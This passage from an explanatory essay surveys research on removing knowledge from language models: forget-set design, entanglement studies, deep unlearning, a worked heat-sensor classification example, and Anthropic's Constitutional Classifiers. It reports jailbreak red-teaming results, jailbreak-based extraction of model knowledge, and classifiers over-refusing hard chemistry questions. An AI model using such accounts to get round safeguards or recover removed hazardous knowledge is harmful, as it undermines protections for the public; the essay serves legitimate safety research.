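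The first model had ordinary training throughout. The others used SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of their training steps, or for all of them. Wybitul and colleagues wanted models that still knew biology but stored it with different degrees of separation, so they kept the reserved part after training.

To check the separation, they ran 1,024 test passages from each domain through each model and averaged the final layer's activations for each passage, so that each domain became a cloud of points with one point per passage. By all three measures of the distance or overlap between clouds, more SGTM moved biology further from the other domains. The largest change came between 40 and 60 percent.

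They then applied three unlearning methods to all six models. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) uses the total with λ described earlier, but gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently. RMU scrambles the model's activations. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values.

WDR's objective contains no biology text. The method removes whatever the retain set does not protect, and the researchers used the forget set only to measure progress and decide when to stop. Researchers can therefore specify what to remove by leaving it out of the retain set, though this retain set also lacked the neighboring subjects.

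Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where their loss on biology had risen by 0.4. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third.

| Method | Loss of retained knowledge in the most disentangled models, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error bars |

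The evidence is strongest for WGA. RMU did very little damage to retained knowledge in any model, so its fourfold improvement only reduced damage that was already small. One RMU result also did not fit the trend, since the model with only 20 percent SGTM did about as well as the most disentangled ones.

Unlearning damaged the models' knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment more than their knowledge of subjects further from biology. No method had examples of these three subjects to preserve. Under WGA, the damage to them was again about four times greater in the ordinary model than in the disentangled ones. Under WDR, the ordinary model was also damaged more, but the error ranges overlapped. RMU showed no clear order.

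This is good evidence that the model affects how precisely a method can remove a subject, since the forget set and the methods were the same throughout. But SGTM also concentrates biology in a few weights, and some of the benefit could come from that rather than from the change in entanglement. The experiment covers only one subject and models of one small size.

### Which facts survive

Entanglement may also affect whether the targeted facts disappear. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured entanglement from source texts instead of activations. They built one network of characters and other entities from the Harry Potter books and another of US senators from Wikipedia, linking entities that appear together. A question had a higher entanglement score if it named more entities, or entities closer to the central ones.

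The researchers asked four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, 1,200 questions about each subject before and after two kinds of unlearning. These were 300 basic questions, each asked in four wordings, including an emotional appeal and a claim of authority. One unlearning method, WHP, retrains the model to continue forget prompts with generic text. The other, GA+KL, raises the loss on the forget set and penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the retain set.

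| Stage | Correlation between entanglement and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Well-connected facts were therefore easier to recall at first and remained so after WHP, but not after GA+KL. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides an answer without disturbing the connections that lead to it. GA+KL alters weights that many forget examples share, so it does the most harm to the best-connected facts. However, the correlations after GA+KL are weak. Even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in recall.

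Shah and colleagues tested for a causal effect by rewording questions to raise or lower their scores without changing the questions' meaning. Raising low scores increased recall under WHP from 0.11 to 0.69 and reduced it under GA+KL from 0.13 to 0.04. Lowering high scores had the opposite effects.

These changes match the correlations, but the starting values under GA+KL do not. Before the rewording, recall was 0.37 for the high-scoring questions and 0.13 for the low-scoring ones, while a negative correlation would suggest the reverse. Naming another person in a question can also give the model a hint. The claim that entanglement causes facts to survive or disappear therefore needs more support, especially for GA+KL.

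### When the forget set does not match the model

A developer usually cannot see exactly what a model has learned, so the forget set may omit facts the model has learned and include facts it has not. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both errors in *Confess What You Know*, using TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can control which facts a model learns about them.

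Kim and colleagues chose 20 authors and divided 15 facts about each into three groups of five. The model learned two of the groups, and one of these went into the forget set. They then added the group that the model had never learned. The numbers below are the average probabilities it gave to the correct answers, before unlearning and after 60 steps:

| Facts | Before | Forget set contains only learned facts | Forget set also contains unlearned facts |
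|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned, omitted from the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors, to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the smaller forget set listed five facts about a person, the model forgot the five omitted facts about that person only about as much as it forgot facts about unrelated authors. Adding the unlearned facts to the forget set hardly improved forgetting, but did much more damage to knowledge the model should have kept.

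The explanation uses gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. If *g*(F) is the gradient for the forget set, *g*(D) the gradient for some other data and η the size of the step, then:

change in loss on D ≈ η × *g*(F) · *g*(D)

The dot product is large when the two directions overlap. The gradient overlapped little with retained knowledge when the model had learned the facts being removed. For facts it had never learned, the model had no specific memory to remove, and the gradient overlapped broadly with everything else.

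Kim and colleagues used plain gradient ascent for this test, with no retain term to limit the damage, so a better method might reduce the harm from extra facts. Even so, the result is a reason not to make a forget set as long as possible just to be safe.

Masking some of the words in a forget set seems to matter less than leaving out a fact entirely. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that unlearning worked almost as well as with complete data until about 30 percent of the forget data was masked. A long document probably expresses its subject in many places, so a method can do without some of the text. But if a separate fact appears nowhere in the set, the remaining text may not make up for it.

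Xu and colleagues deal with coverage by distinguishing a "real" forget set, containing only text from the training data, from an "ideal" one. The ideal set also includes paraphrases and other statements that carry the same information. Nobody can write out the ideal set for a whole subject, so researchers have tried to generate an approximation:

- *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) uses a language model to write textbook-style material about the subject.
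- Xu and colleagues ask the target model itself for the material, including through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. For Harry Potter, their set was half the size of earlier ones and covered more varied material.
- Kim and colleagues ask the target model what it knows about a person, break its answers into simple facts and keep those it repeats consistently.
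- *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) builds a graph of what the model appears to remember about a person, and reports results close to those of methods that start with supplied text.

Text extracted from the target model should match what that model has learned better than a textbook generated by a different model. But a model might not output everything it has learned, even when jailbroken. For a dangerous subject, successful extraction would also produce a concentrated collection of dangerous text, which the developer would have to protect.

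A model's answers alone also cannot determine what it should forget. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, point out that most methods assume an explicit target, but harmful knowledge can be hidden or mixed with useful facts. They look for candidates for removal in confident statements that the evidence does not support. This can find errors, but it can miss dangerous knowledge, which is dangerous because it is accurate. They acknowledge that choosing accurate content for removal requires a policy or information about where the content came from.

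## Could a forget set be written like a classification guide?

Choosing what a model should forget requires a policy, and classification guides are written policies for a similar choice. They suggest an argument about unlearning:

1. Most forget sets that cover a whole subject remove harmless knowledge along with hazardous knowledge.
2. Guides separate the two within one subject by level of detail.
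3. Pairs of forget and retain examples can express that separation.
4. Unlearning could therefore remove specific parameters and keep facts and general descriptions.

A "layered" forget set would work like a classification guide. Published experiments are relevant to the claims about forget sets and paired examples, and DOE's public decisions support the claim about guides. The conclusion is an inference, because the experiments so far have tested boundaries in other places.

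### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that subject-wide forget sets remove too much. When Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology from their models, the models also lost some introductory virology. Wybitul and colleagues found the worst side effects in the subjects closest to biology.

Even with a narrow forget set, an unlearning method may remove too little or damage related knowledge. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports an attempt to remove aquarium fish from an image classifier while keeping other kinds of fish. Several methods removed the category but noticeably reduced accuracy on the other fish, while others preserved that accuracy but removed little. The paper's own method reached zero accuracy on the training images of aquarium fish and kept high accuracy elsewhere, so the result depends on the method as well as the forget set.

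Many topics in classification guides divide a subject by level of detail, but guides also keep some bare facts secret and release some exact numbers. A developer should therefore follow the guides' rulings rather than sort statements by how specific they are.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on paired examples. It introduces SUITE, a dataset built around four topics, including the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. For each topic, the model has to forget 25 facts and keep everything else.

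The training set asks about each fact in two directions. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and a reverse question gives the number and asks which shuttle it was. Each question has 15 wordings. The retain examples include:

- other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight;
- related subjects at increasing distances, such as other shuttles and other accidents;
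- questions with the same form but a different subject, such as Usain Bolt's time over 100 meters;
- questions that use the same word in another sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, a part of the ocean floor.

The test adds indirect questions, which identify the disaster only through clues. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't give the answer to any question about it.

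Peleg and colleagues also trained on a simpler set that had only direct forget questions and retain questions about related subjects. The table compares the Challenger disaster results from the simpler set and the full one. The model was a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. Before unlearning, it got all 25 facts right and answered 51.1 percent of the retain questions correctly.

| Method | Forget facts still recoverable | Retain questions answered correctly |
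|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% → 4% | 23.8% → 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% → 12% | 40.8% → 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% → 100% | 46.9% → 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% → 0% | 47.1% → 50.5% |

GradDiff, a common method, balances the forget loss against the retain loss. NPO makes answers in the forget set less likely than they were in the original model. Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++ trains the model to decline questions from the forget set with a normal sentence.

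The finer boundary helped GradDiff and NPO a lot, although NPO lost a point on the retain questions. It did not help RMU to forget. After RMU training on the simpler set, the capitalized word "Challenger" triggered forgetting wherever it appeared, but the same word in lowercase did not. The forgetting was tied to a word rather than a subject, so it had the same weakness as a search for "Kestrel" that misses a sentence about "the new sensor".

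However, SUITE does not test levels of detail. Five of the 25 facts are general ones about the event, so the model has to forget the outline of the disaster as well as its details. It should still keep what it knows about the event's surroundings.

Scores also fell most on the retain questions closest to the forgotten material. Unlearning all four topics in sequence with JensUn++ lowered the Llama model's score on these questions from 44.0 to 38.7 percent, and the other methods lowered it further. A layered set would have to preserve statements even closer to the forgotten ones, such as a range that may be disclosed for a quantity whose exact value is secret.

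Experiments on images come closer to varying the level of detail. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) describes removing both fine categories and coarse ones, such as retrievers, from the image-recognition model CLIP. Removing a coarse category meant removing all the fine ones within it. The entailment rule for guides has the same consequence, because a picture of a golden retriever is also a picture of a retriever, and a model that can recognize golden retrievers has therefore not forgotten retrievers.

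Coarse categories were generally harder to remove without losing other abilities, which is mildly encouraging for a layered set, because a layered set targets only details. But with some methods, a fine category took more effort to remove than the coarse one that contained it. CLIP was already better at recognizing fine categories, so the difficulty depended on the model as well as the level of detail.

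A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could train a model on documents about a fictional device, use unlearning to remove only the exact values, and check whether the model could still give the general descriptions and permitted ranges. They would also need to check whether it could work out the removed values.

### Twelve statements about Kestrel

Suppose a model has learned 12 statements about Kestrel, the invented heat sensor, and its agency has ruled on each of them:

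| | Statement | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kestrel exists. | Open |
| 2 | Kestrel detects heat. | Open |
| 3 | Cold detectors pick up fainter sources. | Open |
| 4 | Kestrel's range is more than 10 km. | Open |
| 5 | Kestrel uses a coolant. | Open |
| 6 | Kestrel has a supply contract. | Open |
| 7 | Site A builds only Kestrels. | Open |
| 8 | Site A buys only coolant X. | Open |
| 9 | Kestrel has detected a target at 14.2 km. | Secret |
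| 10 | Kestrel's coolant is X. | Secret |
| 11 | Kestrel weighs 23 kg. | Secret |
| 12 | Kestrel cannot detect targets in fog. | Secret |

"Secret" here means classified at any level. Statements 9, 10 and 11 give specific parameters, but the weakness in fog is a bare fact. A developer who kept every bare fact would leave that fact in the model.

This comparison assumes that the unlearning method removes exactly what the forget set contains. A subject-wide set, built from documents about Kestrel and similar sensors, covers all 12 statements, so the model loses them all, including the textbook remark about cold detectors, which reveals nothing about Kestrel. With a layered set, the four secrets go in the forget set and the other eight statements go in the retain set, so the model loses only the secrets.

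The model can still output what Site A builds and buys, though, so a user who asks about the factory can work out the coolant. The layered set therefore keeps only three secrets from the user, although it removed four statements.

The agency could fix this as it would fix an association between documents, by classifying one of the two facts about the factory. If it chooses the purchases, the forget set grows to five statements:

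| Forget set | Secrets denied | Open statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whole subject | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Four secrets only | 3 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Four secrets and the coolant purchases | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |

This arithmetic uses an invented case, and no real method is so exact, but it suggests that closing a gap can take little work once someone has noticed it. A person can check every pair among 12 statements, but a large model has far too many statements for that.

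### Secrets rebuilt from what the model keeps

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied this gap in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They call a fact deeply unlearned if it does not follow from the facts the model keeps under a given set of logical rules. There may be several minimal sets of facts whose removal achieves this. For Kestrel's coolant, one set contains the coolant's name and the purchases, and another contains the name and the factory's product.

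Wu and colleagues score a method against whichever minimal set it comes closest to removing:

recall = facts removed from the minimal set ÷ facts in the minimal set

accuracy = facts kept outside the minimal set ÷ facts outside the minimal set

If a method removed only the coolant's name, its recall would be 1/2 and its accuracy 10/10. Removing all 12 statements would raise recall to 2/2 but reduce accuracy to 0/10.

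They tested four methods on an invented community of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 deduction rules. The methods could remove a target fact by itself without much damage. When the fact also had to be impossible to deduce, the methods either left too many supporting facts in place or lost more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts, even with a single target. Larger models gave better results.

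Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose the supporting facts before unlearning begins. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Starting from the target, ask the model about related people or things and follow the connections. Look for further candidates in the model's internal activations.
2. Discard chains of facts that do not support the target, and those that rely on facts the model does not know.
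3. Find the set of facts that breaks every remaining chain at the lowest total cost, and add it to the forget set.

The penalty for removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. In tests on Harry Potter relationships, with models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, the target fact was still easy to infer when it was the only fact removed. Removing the selected facts as well led to deeper forgetting than this, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact.

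This is close to what a layered forget set needs, but confidence is a poor measure of a fact's value to the public. If a model has higher confidence in a trivial fact than in a safety warning, the procedure would remove the warning. A guide's writers could instead weight each fact by its public benefit, which officials already consider when they declassify information. The procedure also leaves intact any chains it doesn't find.

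For some dangers there may be no complete list of chains. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can rebuild a removed ability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. They point out that a fact can be fairly self-contained, whereas an ability draws on many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from several fields. A developer can list a fact such as Kestrel's coolant and look for statements that imply it, but the ability to design a good heat sensor doesn't consist of a single statement that the developer could remove.

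### Differences between guides and forget sets

People who apply a guide still know the information they protect, while unlearning changes what the model knows. A reviewer can spot the name of Kestrel's coolant in a manual only because she knows it. A model that has lost the name can't watch for it, and Barez and colleagues warn that removing detailed knowledge of security flaws could leave a model unable to recognize similar flaws. The best reply is that the model should have the role of the public reader, not the reviewer. A reader of a redacted report doesn't know the secrets either, and a separate system that still knows them can do the reviewing.

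Another difference is that a guide states propositions, whereas a forget set gives examples. In a guide, "any narrower statement" about Kestrel's range covers "14 km", "between 10 and 20 km" and the same distances in miles, even in sentences that nobody has written yet. An unlearning method has to generalize from its examples to all of these without also removing "more than 10 km".

A developer can write many examples for each topic, and the results from SUITE suggest that this helps. Peleg and colleagues tried questions in French and Spanish, role-playing and other tricks that were absent from training, and these raised the share of recoverable facts by at most 2 percentage points. So forgetting can carry over to new wordings, but it is still uncertain whether a method can remove one statement about a quantity and keep another.

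A capable model might also calculate a secret parameter from general physics. If the open statements determine the value, a forget set can protect it only by removing some of the physics. But many parameters are design choices. If fifty coolants would work, a model cannot work out from physics alone which one Kestrel's designers picked.

That reply is convincing when the goal is to protect the secrets of an existing device, but much weaker when the goal is to stop someone from building their own, because any of the fifty coolants would work. AI developers who worry about weapons mostly want to stop people from building them. DOE has both goals, so some of its rulings would be of little use to AI developers.

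A value that has stayed secret may also never have appeared in the training data. The model then has nothing to forget, and Kim and colleagues found that putting facts a model never learned in a forget set damages its other knowledge. Even after successful removal, a user can supply missing information in the prompt, which *UnUnlearning* (2024) presents as a reason developers still need content filters. For example, a user who doesn't know the secret could paste in a textbook that helps the model work it out.

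Doubtful cases are harder to handle in training than in document review. A reviewer who is unsure about a sentence can refer it to someone with more authority, but a developer can't do this in the middle of a weight update. The developer can instead leave a doubtful example out of both the forget set and the retain set until an expert has ruled on it. This only partly solves the problem, because unlearning similar examples may remove the same knowledge anyway, and some doubts arise only when a user asks a question that nobody foresaw.

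DOE can revise a guide one topic at a time by replacing a page, but a developer who revises a forget set has to train the model again. Barez and colleagues note that each round of training starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded. They also expect developers to revise their targets repeatedly, as people discover new ways for a harmful ability to appear.

The SUITE results are fairly encouraging. After JensUn++ removed four topics one after another, the facts from the first three did not come back. On the Llama model, the score on retain questions fell only from 53.2 to 51.6 percent. But DOE's guides contain thousands of topics, so it might be safer to keep the original model and apply the whole forget set to it after each revision. This would also restore anything officials had since declassified. Weights that were already published would stay out of date, though a published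 report cannot be recalled either.

Finally, an exact forget set would be more dangerous than the guide it was based on. Topic 104.2 protects the identity of Kestrel's coolant without naming it, but a forget example would have to include the name. Thousands of such examples would put the secrets in one place, and the retain set would show exactly where each one begins. The developer could do the work in a cleared facility or use less sensitive substitutes, as WMDP does. Substitutes are safer, but they lose the precise boundary that was the reason for using a layered set.

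*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a way to avoid listing the secrets at all. The developer specifies only what the model should keep, and training makes it forget everything else, using text that the model itself generates:

total loss = λ × forgetting loss + (1 − λ) × retention loss

The eight open statements about Kestrel could serve as the list, and the agency could publish it. But the model would also lose all its other knowledge, harmless or not. This approach might suit a product with one narrow purpose, but not a general assistant.

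### Classifiers trained from written rules

AI developers already use something closer to a guide. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, like its nuclear classifier, screen conversations with Claude. The company trains them from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

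*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the lists for a version that covers chemical weapons. The harmful list has broad entries, such as producing certain internationally controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry, the properties of household chemicals, and "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons themselves. This last entry divides a subject by level of detail, as many of DOE's topics do. Each entry describes a kind of content, so the rules don't have to contain any secrets.

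Turning the rules into a working classifier takes several steps:

1. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions for every entry on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and imitating known jailbreaks.
4. Developers add a pool of ordinary harmless conversations.
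5. They train one classifier on users' messages and another on Claude's answers. The second scores an answer as Claude produces it and can stop it partway through.
6. They choose the scores at which the classifiers block a conversation, keeping false alarms on test conversations below set limits.

The harmless list is essential. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples based on it but kept the pool of ordinary conversations, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks, and including the list improved robustness by more than 40 percent. Classifiers are not unlearning methods, but this result agrees with the finding from SUITE that a system learns a fine boundary better from examples on both sides of it.

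### Refusals and errors

In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version, 183 active participants failed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But that version was impractical because it also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version trained from the same rules refused about 1.74 percent.

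The chemical weapons version reduced the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025, and one team found a universal jailbreak.

The average refusal rate understates how often the classifiers make mistakes near the boundary. Sharma and colleagues tested them on harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the easier questions, from MMLU, and 26.05 percent of the very difficult ones, from GPQA. The students and chemists who most need detailed answers would therefore be refused most often. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was probably that the smaller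 ones were not good enough at chemistry. DOE avoids this problem by appointing reviewers who know the subject.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the question. A harmless-looking answer can be dangerous in context, just as two open facts can reveal a secret by association. Judging question and answer together reduced the rate of serious vulnerabilities from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. Someone who collected the two facts about Kestrel's factory in separate conversations could still combine them.

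The final system also has a counterpart to referral. A detector that uses very little compute screens every conversation by reading Claude's internal activations, and passes the suspicious conversations, about 5.5 percent, to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager. The system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic in a month-long trial, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the escalated conversations were flagged. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

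The improvement in refusals is smaller than it may appear. Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent reported for the original system. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared the old and new designs, they gave the old one a refusal rate of 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about 32 percent.

A referral to DOE can lead to a new ruling, but escalation only passes the case to a stronger classifier, which applies what it has already learned. People have to change the rules later. Sharma and colleagues did this in early experiments by adding harmless categories that a previous version had refused too often and then training again.

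Classifiers avoid several of the difficulties with layered forget sets. Developers can revise the rules without changing the main model, and they can adjust the threshold if there are too many refusals. But classifiers offer little protection once a model's weights are public.

The method of turning rules into examples might help there too, because it produces labeled examples from both sides of a written boundary, which a layered forget set needs. Sharma and colleagues note that developers can use the examples to train other kinds of safeguard. Using them for unlearning would be a further step, and the harmful examples would need protection, since a model without safety training wrote them to be as informative as possible.
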